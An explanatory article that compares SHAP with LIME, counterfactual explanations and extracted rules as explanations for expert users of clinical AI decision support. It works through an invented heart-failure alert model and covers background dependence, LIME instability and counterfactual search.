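# Counterfactual explanations, extracted rules and LIME compared with SHAP for expert users of AI decision support

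## The decision, the expert and the SHAP baseline

Explainable artificial intelligence is research into methods that make the outputs of machine learning models understandable to their users. Many of these methods serve decision support, where a model computes a score, a class or an alert for one case and a person decides what to do about it. The expert user who makes that decision may be a cardiologist, a fraud analyst or a therapist, and is trained in the domain but usually not in machine learning. The advice is the model's output as the expert sees it. Accurate models are often black boxes, too complex for anyone to follow from input to output, so developers add an explanation to the advice.

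*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind for chronic heart failure. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, uses seven blood values to predict the risk of decompensation, an acute worsening of the disease. If the risk exceeds 67%, the system alerts the cardiologist, who examines the data, weighs the prediction against the patient's history and may then call the patient, order tests, change the medication or advise admission. The system takes none of these steps itself. Haas and colleagues had only 173 observations to build and test the model and consider it unfit for clinical use. They built it to generate realistic explanations for clinicians to judge.

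The cardiologist needs the explanation mainly to check the advice. She compares the features behind an alert with what she knows of the patient and the disease, and if they disagree, she looks more closely or overrides the alert. The explanation may also point to a finding that needs treatment and help her justify the decision to a colleague or a patient. The EU AI Act adds a legal reason, since it sets transparency and human-oversight requirements for high-risk systems, which often include clinical ones.

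Explanation is one of several ways to make a system's advice safe to use, and not every system needs it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the need to incompleteness, meaning that the developers could not write everything that matters into the problem the model solves. One of their examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. Postal-code sorting has no comparable gap and runs without explanations. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, point out that clinicians also act on monitors whose workings they cannot inspect, such as pulse oximeters, when the evidence of benefit is good enough.

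### Terms and questions

SHAP, LIME, counterfactual explanations and extracted rules are all post-hoc explanations, which a program computes after training without changing the model. An explanation is local if it concerns one output, such as the alert for one patient, and global if it describes the model's behaviour over all cases. Wang and colleagues consider local explanations more important in practice in anaesthesia, because the anaesthetist decides about one patient at a time. They reserve global explanations for auditing the model, which is suspect if it relies on features that contradict known physiology.

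Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. It is easy to confuse with plausibility. A cardiologist may find an explanation convincing because it lists the blood values she would have listed herself, even if the model used others. Wang and colleagues make this point about heatmaps on medical images, which can highlight anatomy that seems relevant and still misrepresent what the model computed.

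An explanation is stable if it changes little when someone recomputes it, when the case changes slightly or when developers retrain the model. If two colleagues open the same record and find different reasons for the same alert, the explanation is unstable. Overreliance is accepting the model's advice when it is wrong. Haas and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists with heatmaps reached higher diagnostic accuracy than those without, but overruled the model's errors less often. An explanation can therefore improve accuracy on average and still weaken the expert's check on the model, which it is supposed to support.

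The methods differ in what the expert can learn from them. SHAP and LIME are feature attribution methods, which give each input feature a signed number showing how much it contributed to the output. LIME gets these numbers by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for inputs close to the case. A counterfactual explanation is a similar version of the case with a different output, and it shows the expert what would have changed the output. An extracted rule is an if-then statement that reproduces the model's behaviour, for one case or for the whole model, and it shows which conditions are enough to produce the output.

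### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of explanations into three levels, whose names are still used. One level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. A program scores the explanations on a formal measure that stands in for quality. For example, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, scored eight explanation methods on 21 such measures. They had designed the measures themselves, and their own method did best. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but someone has to show separately that a higher score means a better explanation for a person.

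Human-grounded evaluation tests real people, usually non-experts, on simplified tasks. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what must change for the output to change. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, reports an early example. People recruited online were given an invented sickness score that assigned 5 points for fever or cough alone, 2 points for both and none for neither. They then divided the credit for a score of 2 between the two symptoms. In this task and a similar one about shared winnings, the most common answers matched SHAP much better than they matched the competing methods. This is decent evidence that SHAP divides credit in a way people find natural on very small problems, but it has little bearing on a cardiologist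 responding to an alert.

Application-grounded evaluation, in which real experts do their real task on real data, is the most direct test of explanations and the rarest. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a shortened version of the task where experts are scarce, and they recommend human-written explanations as a baseline. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% relied on feedback from healthcare professionals. Haas and colleagues set out to run an application-grounded evaluation themselves but dropped the label because no clinic was using the prototype yet and their interviews did not fully resemble the real task.

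### An invented patient

A small invented model serves as an example for comparing the methods. It raises an alert if NT-proBNP is above 2,000 pg/ml and either creatinine is above 1.5 mg/dl or sodium is below 135 mmol/l. NT-proBNP is a protein fragment that the heart releases under strain. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly, and low sodium often accompanies severe heart failure. All three are among the seven values in the prototype by Haas and colleagues, but the thresholds are made up and have no clinical standing.

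The patient has an NT-proBNP of 2,600, a creatinine of 1.8 and a sodium of 139. The patient meets the NT-proBNP and creatinine conditions but not the sodium condition, and the model raises the alert. The output is 1 for an alert and 0 for no alert.

This model is small enough to read as a rule, so nobody needs a method to explain it. That makes it useful for testing explanation methods, because anyone who knows the rule can check each explanation against it.

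SHAP also needs a background, a set of cases to compare the patient with. In the invented background, each of the three conditions holds in half the cases, independently of the others. At least one of the creatinine and sodium conditions then holds in three quarters of the cases, so the average output is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The patient's output is 1, and SHAP divides the difference, 0.625, among the three features.

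### The Shapley value, worked through

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the total value of a game fairly among the players. In the application to models, which *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets out, the model takes the place of the game and the features take the place of the players. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

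$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all *M* features and *S* is any group of features without *i*. The value function *v*(*S*) is the expected output when the features in *S* have the patient's values and the rest vary as they do in the background. The bracket is the change in expected output when feature *i* joins the group. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

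*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives a method that is equivalent to the formula but easier to do by hand. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature makes. For the invented patient, this takes eight expected outputs.

| Features fixed at the patient's values | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.375 |
| NT-proBNP | 0.75 |
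| creatinine | 0.5 |
| sodium | 0.25 |
| NT-proBNP and creatinine | 1 |
| NT-proBNP and sodium | 0.5 |
| creatinine and sodium | 0.5 |
| all three | 1 |

With NT-proBNP fixed at 2,600, for example, an alert follows if the creatinine or the sodium condition holds, which is three quarters of the time. With only sodium fixed at 139, an alert requires both high NT-proBNP and high creatinine, which is one quarter of the time. The three features can be fixed in six orders, and each row below gives the change when each feature is fixed.

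| Order of entry | NT-proBNP | Creatinine | Sodium |
|---|---|---|---|
| NT-proBNP, creatinine, sodium | +0.375 | +0.250 | 0 |
| NT-proBNP, sodium, creatinine | +0.375 | +0.500 | −0.250 |
| creatinine, NT-proBNP, sodium | +0.500 | +0.125 | 0 |
| creatinine, sodium, NT-proBNP | +0.500 | +0.125 | 0 |
| sodium, NT-proBNP, creatinine | +0.250 | +0.500 | −0.125 |
| sodium, creatinine, NT-proBNP | +0.500 | +0.250 | −0.125 |
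| **Average (SHAP value)** | **+0.417** | **+0.292** | **−0.083** |

The three averages add up to 0.625, and adding the background average of 0.375 gives the output of 1. NT-proBNP gets the most credit because no alert is possible without it. Sodium gets a small negative number because a normal sodium closes one of the two routes to an alert. For this patient the other route is open, so the sodium value makes no difference to the actual output. Its negative number comes from the orders in which sodium enters before creatinine.

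### Why SHAP became the default

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, a base value plus one number per feature. They proved that, among explanations of this form, only those using Shapley values have three properties together. Local accuracy means that the base value and the feature numbers add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if developers change a model so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, the feature's number does not fall.

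Local accuracy is the SHAP property that an expert can see, because the bars account for the whole score. But this holds only for the score that SHAP explained. In *HepDecide*, a prototype for chronic liver disease, the SHAP values explain the models before calibration, which adjusts raw scores to match observed frequencies. If a screen shows a calibrated risk beside these bars, the bars will not add up to that risk.

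Speed mattered as much, because an exact calculation straight from the formula needs every possible group of features. Three features make eight groups, but one dataset that Lundberg and colleagues used has 333 features, and the number of groups has 101 digits. Their algorithm, TreeExplainer, uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values in manageable time. They estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce the basic explanations for that dataset, and would still have left noise in the values. TreeExplainer has no sampling noise, so the same model, case and settings give the same values every time. It also works on forests and boosted trees, which are the usual choice for tabular data. The review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) covers other estimators for linear models, deep networks and models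 of any type.

A SHAP result fits in a bar chart, a format clinicians tend to like. *HepDecide* shows only the five largest contributors for each patient, which fit on one dashboard panel, and marks each as above, within or below the clinical reference range. In the developers' re-analysis, the top five features accounted for 58 to 73% of the total attribution, depending on the model, so a chart this short can omit up to 42% of it.

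Recent reviews confirm that SHAP is the leading explanation method in much of medicine. Wang and colleagues call it the dominant method in anaesthesia prediction. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, found an explanation method in 64 of 75 sepsis studies, most often SHAP. In the scoping review *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 21 of the 22 studies that used an explanation method used SHAP and one used LIME. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, a guide for developers, recommends SHAP or LIME, among other methods, for interpreting the clinical features once the best model has been chosen.

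SHAP is not always the most widely used method. Among the studies in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, 45 ranked features by overall importance, while nine used SHAP, three used counterfactual explanations and one used LIME. In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) found explicit explanation methods of any type in only 16 of 169 studies.

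Frequent use in publications is also weak evidence of use at the bedside. Mazza and colleagues note that the sepsis studies mostly reported a global ranking of features, which describes the model but gives a doctor no information about an individual patient. Few of the studies linked the explanations to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did.

### What a SHAP chart leaves out

SHAP values depend on the background cases. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result holds for a fixed value function, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of this function remains open and has consequences. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that if absent features take their values from background cases, the SHAP value is the average of separate comparisons between the patient and each of those cases, so a different background can give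 a different average. The table keeps the invented patient and model the same and changes only the background.

| Background | Average output | NT-proBNP | Creatinine | Sodium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each condition holds half the time | 0.375 | +0.417 | +0.292 | −0.083 |
| Same, but NT-proBNP is above 2,000 in nine cases of ten | 0.675 | +0.083 | +0.358 | −0.117 |
| One healthy reference case, no condition holds | 0 | +0.500 | +0.500 | 0 |

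The comparison group in the middle row might be patients at a heart-failure clinic. Nearly all of them have a high NT-proBNP, so it hardly sets this patient apart, and creatinine becomes the longest bar. All three rows show correct SHAP values, but a cardiologist who does not know which comparison group the chart uses cannot tell what "contributed most" means.

Correlated features cause a related difficulty when developers decide how to fill in absent values. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common options: draw the values at random, draw them from a distribution that takes the known values into account, or follow a causal model of the data. The first two options are equivalent when features are independent but can differ greatly when features are correlated.

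Suppose the invented patient's record also includes eGFR, an estimate of kidney filtration that laboratories derive from creatinine, but the model doesn't use it. In the background data, a low eGFR and a high creatinine always occur together. If the program draws absent values at random, eGFR gets 0 and creatinine keeps its +0.292. If the program takes the known values into account, a low eGFR implies a high creatinine, and the two features get +0.115 each. The creatinine bar is then less than half as long as before, and eGFR has a bar of the same length even though the model ignores it.

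*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) is about this choice. Random drawing is better for an expert who wants to check what the model did, since a feature the model does not use gets no credit. However, it involves running the model on patients who cannot exist, such as one whose kidneys are failing by one measure and healthy by another. The conditional version avoids such patients, but the developers usually do not know the conditional distribution and have to estimate it, which introduces errors. By default, TreeExplainer approximates conditional expectations by following the paths of the trees, but it also has an option that treats the features as independent. Few experts will know which of the two they are looking at. Wang and colleagues point out that SHAP may split the credit arbitrarily between creatinine and eGFR.

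SHAP also gives one number per feature even where features work only in combination. In the invented model, a high creatinine matters only if NT-proBNP is above 2,000, but the three bars don't show this. An ordinary point score, in which a high creatinine raises every patient's risk, could produce exactly the same chart. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledged the problem and proposed SHAP interaction values, which separate the effect of each feature from the effects of pairs. For the invented patient, these values split creatinine's +0.292 into +0.104 for creatinine itself and +0.188 for its share in the pairs with NT-proBNP and sodium. The expert then has to read a matrix instead of a bar chart, with nine numbers for three features and 49 for the seven in the heart-failure prototype.

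Finally, the chart does not show what would change the output. With a normal creatinine of 1.4, the alert disappears and the output falls from 1 to 0, whereas subtracting the creatinine bar would give about 0.71. Lowering the sodium from 139 to 130 changes nothing, although sodium has its own bar. The chart also omits the thresholds. A patient with an NT-proBNP of 9,000 and otherwise the same values gets the same +0.417 as the patient with 2,600, so a doctor who sees only the chart cannot tell which of them is close to the threshold. Reference ranges such as those in *HepDecide* help her read the blood values, but they are the laboratory's limits, and the model may switch its output at different values.

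## Producing and checking a LIME explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, a year before SHAP appeared. LIME is based on the idea that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave almost linearly for cases close to one patient. It fits a linear model, the surrogate, to the complex model's outputs for such cases, and the surrogate's weights are the explanation. LIME works with any model because it needs only the outputs.

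### From one patient to a set of weights

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, set out the steps for tabular data.

1. The program cuts each feature into bins, by default at the quartiles of the training data, and notes which bin the patient is in.
2. It makes up artificial patients, the samples. For each feature it picks a bin at random and draws a value from that bin.
3. It runs the black box on every sample and records the output.
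4. It recodes each feature as 1 if the sample is in the same bin as the patient and 0 if not, and it gives more weight to samples that are close to the patient.
5. It fits a linear model to the outputs, with the recoded features as inputs, and displays the weights as bars.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one optimisation problem:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

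Here *f* is the black box, *x* is the patient and *g* is a candidate from the family *G* of simple models. The loss measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near the patient:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each *z* is a sample and *z′* is its code of ones and zeros. The kernel π turns the distance *D* between the sample and the patient into a weight, and the kernel width σ sets how fast that weight falls with distance. The complexity term Ω keeps the explanation short. In the original version, it is zero for up to *K* features and infinite beyond that. The program approximates this by choosing *K* features with the Lasso, a regression that drops weak features, and then refitting their weights by least squares.

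The user therefore has to choose the kernel width, the number of samples, the number of features and the bins. Published experiments use anything from 1,000 to 15,000 samples. The final fit also usually includes a ridge penalty, a setting that users easily overlook. The penalty shrinks the weights towards zero to keep a regression from fitting noise in the data, but Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) point out in *OptiLIME* that the samples contain no noise, because their outputs come straight from the model. In their toy example, the default penalty badly distorted the slope, most of all with a narrow kernel.

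Some versions of LIME fit the surrogate to standardised values instead of bins. A weight is then the change in output per standard deviation of the feature. With bins, it is the difference in output between values in the patient's bin and values outside it. The bars look the same in both versions, so the expert needs a label on the screen to know which one she is reading.

### LIME for the invented patient

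For the invented patient, suppose first that the bins match the model's thresholds. LIME then codes each feature by whether the sample is on the same side of the threshold as the patient, which gives eight combinations. The last column shows the weight of each combination if each changed feature divides the weight by four.

| NT-proBNP same side | Creatinine same side | Sodium same side | Model's output | Weight with the kernel |
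|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 1/4 |
| yes | no | yes | 0 | 1/4 |
| yes | no | no | 1 | 1/16 |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | 1/4 |
| no | yes | no | 0 | 1/16 |
| no | no | yes | 0 | 1/16 |
| no | no | no | 0 | 1/64 |

If all eight rows count equally, a feature's weight is the average output in its "yes" rows minus the average in its "no" rows. For NT-proBNP that is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, for creatinine 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and for sodium 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The next table compares this result with those from two kernels. R-squared is the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The fitted value is the surrogate's output for the patient, for whom the model's own output is 1.

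| Each changed feature cuts the weight to | NT-proBNP | Creatinine | Sodium | R-squared | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no cut, all rows equal | +0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| a quarter | +0.84 | +0.64 | −0.16 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| a ninth | +0.91 | +0.81 | −0.09 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Narrowing the kernel raises creatinine's weight from a third of NT-proBNP's to three quarters and then to almost nine tenths, although the patient and the model are the same in every row. With the standard background, creatinine's SHAP value was 70% of NT-proBNP's. As the kernel narrows further, the weights approach 1, 1 and 0, which are the changes in output when only one feature changes at a time. A wide kernel averages over patients who differ in several ways at once. Both are legitimate descriptions of the model, but a cardiologist who sees only the bars cannot tell which one she is looking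 at.

LIME's weights add up to the surrogate's output, not to the model's as SHAP values do. With equal weighting, the bars leave out a quarter of this patient's score.

Developers also cannot copy a kernel width from one publication to another, because the formulas differ. Ribeiro and colleagues divide the squared distance by the square of the width (σ²), Garreau and von Luxburg by twice the square of the width, and Visani and colleagues by the width itself. When distance is measured on the codes, the quarter-weight kernel has a width of 0.85, 0.60 or 0.72 in these formulas, respectively.

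### When the bins miss the model's thresholds

A real LIME program has no access to the model's thresholds and usually divides each feature at its quartiles. In the invented background, each condition holds in half the cases, so the thresholds are medians and therefore fall on bin edges. The result gets worse even with the thresholds in this most favourable position. A creatinine of 1.8 is in one of the two upper quartiles, so the code 0 covers the other three quartiles, one of which is also above 1.5. The weights shrink by a third, to 0.50, 0.17 and −0.17, and R-squared falls from 0.73 to 0.24.

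LIME can also give a feature the wrong sign. In the heart-failure clinic from the SHAP comparison, nine patients in ten have an NT-proBNP above 2,000. Suppose the lowest quartile there reaches up to 3,000, so that this patient, with 2,600, is in the lowest bin. About 60% of the samples in that bin exceed 2,000, as do all the samples in the other three bins. If all samples count equally, NT-proBNP gets a weight of −0.30. It then looks like evidence against the alert, although no alert is possible without a high value. If the program measures distance on the codes, no kernel width makes this weight positive. SHAP gave the feature a small positive number for the same clinic.

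Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, show that this kind of problem also arises beyond made-up examples. They analysed the default tabular version of LIME and found that it produces artefacts that can mislead when the model divides the input space into blocks, as decision trees and the forests built from them do.

### What the theory guarantees

The existing guarantees are for simpler models. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg assumed a black box that is itself linear, dropped the penalty and measured distance on the actual values instead of the codes. Under these conditions, LIME's weights are proportional to the black box's slopes, a feature the black box ignores gets a weight of about zero, and with enough samples repeated runs settle on the same weights.

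The same analysis revealed two weaknesses. One test model had ten features but used only two, with slopes of +10 and −10. LIME gave them weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although their effects were equally strong. The ratio of weight to slope depends on the kernel width and on where the patient's value falls within its bin. When the researchers lowered the width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation, even though the model still used it. They also proved that the surrogate's error at the explained case does not generally shrink to zero, however many samples the program draws. They advise against reading much into the size of the weights, and they expect more complicated models to make these problems worse.

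### Instability between runs

Because LIME's samples are random, two runs on the same patient can produce different explanations. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest on a standard breast cancer dataset with 30 features and ran LIME 100 times on one case, with 1,000 samples and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order varied.

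The invented patient shows where such changes come from. With 100 equally weighted samples, each weight has a standard error of about 0.05, so one run may put creatinine at 0.21 and sodium at −0.28, and another may put them at 0.28 and −0.21. Their true weights are equal in size, so chance determines which bar is longer, however many samples are used. If the screen has room for two features, the cardiologist sees creatinine in half the runs and sodium in the other half. The quarter-weight kernel removes the problem for this patient, since 0.64 and 0.16 are too far apart for chance to reverse their order.

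LIME explanations are harder to produce reliably when a model has many features. *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of samples that is enough, with high probability, to bring the weights within a chosen distance of the values they would reach with unlimited samples. Each additional feature multiplies this number by more than 16, and narrowing the kernel also raises it exponentially. The number covers the worst case, so it is a poor guide to how many samples a typical model needs, but having many features also causes problems in practice. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) applied LIME to a credit-scoring model with 100 features and got many small bars of nearly equal length. With that many features, all samples are about equally far from the case, so the kernel no longer separates near samples from distant ones. Visani and colleagues reduced the model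 to 20 features before continuing.

Their two indices measure stability over repeated runs on the same case. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) takes every pair of runs, computes the share of selected features that the two have in common, and averages the shares. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) builds a 95% confidence interval around each feature's weight in every run, counts how many pairs of intervals overlap for each feature, and averages over the features. Both indices go from 0 to 100. For the invented patient with two features on screen and equal weighting, half the pairs of runs agree on both features and half on only one, so the VSI is about 75. The CSI is close to 100, because whenever creatinine appears, its weight is about the same. A developer who computed only the CSI would miss that the selected features change between runs. The CSI is also lenient, because noisier runs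 have wider intervals, which overlap easily.

In the credit example, Visani and colleagues ran LIME ten times on one applicant whom the model had correctly classed as a good payer. With suitable settings, the indices were high, and the main reasons LIME gave were a good credit bureau score and no months with unpaid instalments. With a badly chosen kernel width and ridge penalty, every run gave a different explanation. Computing both indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop.

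### Repairs

S-LIME, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses a statistical test to decide how many samples to draw instead of fixing the number in advance. Before adding each feature, the program tests whether the best candidate would still beat the runner-up on new samples. If the lead is only half as large as the test requires, the program draws four times as many samples and starts again. Zhou and colleagues compared the resulting explanations using the Jaccard index, the number of features two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either.

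| Case | LIME, top five features | S-LIME, top five features |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, random forest | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis, recurrent neural network, patient 1 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Sepsis, recurrent neural network, patient 2 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

The sepsis model had 600 inputs (25 measurements for each of 24 hours), and plain LIME was close to useless on it. However, the comparison gives S-LIME an advantage, because it could draw up to 10,000 samples for the cancer case and 100,000 for the sepsis cases, against 1,000 for LIME. Raising LIME's sample count would produce part of the gain. With S-LIME's test, nobody has to guess that count in advance. The test cannot settle a tie, such as the one between creatinine and sodium, so the program runs to its limit and then picks one of the two. Zhou and colleagues also note that S-LIME deals only with random sampling and leaves users to choose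 the kernel width.

OptiLIME automates the choice of kernel width. Visani and colleagues found that a wider kernel makes LIME more stable but lowers R-squared, so the user sets a minimum R-squared and OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. They tried it on a model of mortality risk with 79 features from a large American health survey and set the minimum at 0.9. The kernel width and the weights differed from person to person. One more year of age raised the risk score by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. Because OptiLIME fits a separate kernel to each patient, bars for two patients may refer to neighbourhoods of different sizes.

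Another variant, DLIME, uses real training cases from the patient's cluster instead of random samples. Repeated runs then agree, but both groups of researchers note that the fit may be poor where there are few similar patients, and the program needs access to the training data. BayLIME adds prior knowledge to the regression to steady the weights.

In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) catalogued 48 variants of LIME, 20 of which address stability. Half of the variants had no public code, and many of the papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME, so there is little basis for saying which variant is best. In their 2026 review of clinical work, Wang and colleagues still consider LIME too unstable for high-stakes decisions and suggest that this partly explains SHAP's lead in anaesthesia.

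### Checks before an expert sees the output

A developer should first check how closely the surrogate matches the model, using the surrogate's fitted value for the patient and its R-squared on the weighted samples. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing users such an estimate of faithfulness. There is no agreed minimum for R-squared, and the 0.9 threshold from Visani and colleagues is demanding. By that standard, the system should not show the quartile-bin explanation for the invented patient, because its R-squared is 0.24.

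The next check is to repeat the run at least ten times with different random seeds, then compute both indices and the range of each weight. Many developers fix the seed so that colleagues who open the same record see the same bars. This is sensible on a live system, but it hides the instability, so the repeated runs have to come first. If features are still tied after the number of samples is increased, the screen should show them as tied.

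LIME's settings need to be tested in the same way. If halving or doubling the kernel width, or moving the bin edges, changes the sign or order of the main features, the explanation depends on a choice that the expert did not make and cannot see. If the model has dozens of features, reducing their number is better than relying on LIME to find the right ones.

A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model, as Visani and colleagues warn. With enough samples, LIME would give NT-proBNP the same misleading −0.30 every time. Yet lowering the patient's NT-proBNP to 1,900 and running the model again makes the alert disappear, which contradicts the negative weight. Repeating this check for each of the top few features, one at a time, takes almost no computation and catches sign errors that the stability indices miss.

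Finally, developers can try their settings on a model whose workings they know. Ribeiro and colleagues trained small decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words per text, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. The test is worth repeating on one's own data, because their texts required no binning and the test therefore could not detect binning errors.

### When LIME is still worth using

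LIME works best on text, where it deletes words instead of drawing values from bins, and the expert can read the result in the document itself. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, a 2020 theoretical study, gives exact formulas for the weights when there are many samples and confirms that the weights are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. Crowd workers without machine learning training then marked words for removal. After three rounds, which took less than 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifier did much better on web pages from outside the newsgroups. A hospital that classifies referral letters or therapy notes could use LIME to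 look for similar faults.

LIME also works when the user can reach a model only through a supplier's interface, whereas TreeExplainer has to read the trees themselves. This advantage over SHAP is limited, because other SHAP estimators work with any type of model. A supplier could deceive an auditor who relies on LIME. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which a biased model detected LIME's artificial samples and gave unbiased outputs for them.

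The remaining reason to use LIME is speed. Ribeiro and colleagues explained one output of a random forest with 1,000 trees in less than three seconds, using 5,000 samples, though an image network needed about ten minutes. Wang and colleagues see a use for LIME in exploratory research and where explanations must appear almost in real time. However, checking stability with ten runs takes ten times as long, so a live system has to rely on settings that the developers tested beforehand. For tree models on tabular data, LIME offers little speed advantage over TreeExplainer.

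## Producing and checking counterfactual explanations

Lowering the patient's NT-proBNP to 1,900 and rerunning the model showed that the negative weight LIME gave NT-proBNP had the wrong sign. The altered patient gets no alert, so this case is a counterfactual explanation found by hand. A program can search for such cases systematically and return the one closest to the real patient.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a loan applicant learns that the bank would have approved the loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. This should help her understand the decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without needing to know how the model works. A doctor who receives an alert, however, makes the decision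 herself, using data about her patient. She would use a counterfactual mainly to see which values the alert depends on and how much they would have to change to produce a different output.

### The search for the nearest answer

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until the outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the inputs until the output reaches a target:

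$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the patient, *x′* is the altered patient, *f* is the model and *y′* is the target output. The squared term penalises missing the target, *d* measures how much *x′* differs from *x*, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The distance must account for features being in different units. In raw numbers, a change of 600 in NT-proBNP is far larger than a change of 0.3 in creatinine. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of its typical spread. The MAD is the median of the absolute differences between each case's value and the feature's median.

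$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

A feature that varies widely among patients can then change a lot while adding little to the distance. Adding up absolute changes also favours counterfactuals that alter only a few features, whereas adding up squared changes favours many small alterations. A feature's MAD is zero if more than half the cases share the same value, so such features need a different scale.

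Because the invented patient's sodium is normal, lowering either NT-proBNP to 2,000 or creatinine to 1.5 cancels the alert. The table gives the distances for two invented spreads of NT-proBNP, with the spread of creatinine held at 0.2.

| Change that cancels the alert | Distance if the NT-proBNP spread is 800 | Distance if it is 300 |
|---|---|---|
| NT-proBNP from 2,600 to 2,000 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Creatinine from 1.8 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

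The program returns the change in NT-proBNP when the spread is 800 and the change in creatinine when it is 300. Two hospitals that use the same model but measure the spread on their own patients could therefore give their doctors different explanations for the same patient.

In the example, the target is 0, so leaving the patient unchanged misses it by 1 and gives a loss of λ. The counterfactual in the first column has a loss of 0.75. If λ is below 0.75, changing nothing gives the lowest loss, so the program raises λ until the output reaches the target.

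Wachter and colleagues tested several distances on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. When distance was measured by squared changes in raw units, one student's grade average went from 3.7 to an impossible −1.6. With the MAD-scaled distance, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell from 48 to 32.4. For two Black students, the counterfactual included changing their race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race.

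Counterfactuals for clinical data are also often short. *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI* (2026) explains an established score for heart disease risk. Changing one feature moved 47% of cases to a different risk category, and another 35% needed two changes. Systolic blood pressure and total cholesterol each appeared in more than 40% of the counterfactuals. Explanations of why a case was in its current category were usually longer, with five or more features in nearly 77% of cases.

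### DiCE: several answers within set limits

A single answer is of little use if it changes the patient's age or a laboratory value that the doctor already distrusts. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for *k* answers at once:

$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\mathrm{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K),\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

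The first term penalises answers that do not produce the desired output *y*, and the second penalises distance from the patient. The third rewards variety, using the determinant of *K*, a table of similarities between the answers. For two answers, the determinant is near 0 if they are almost identical and approaches 1 as the distance between them grows.

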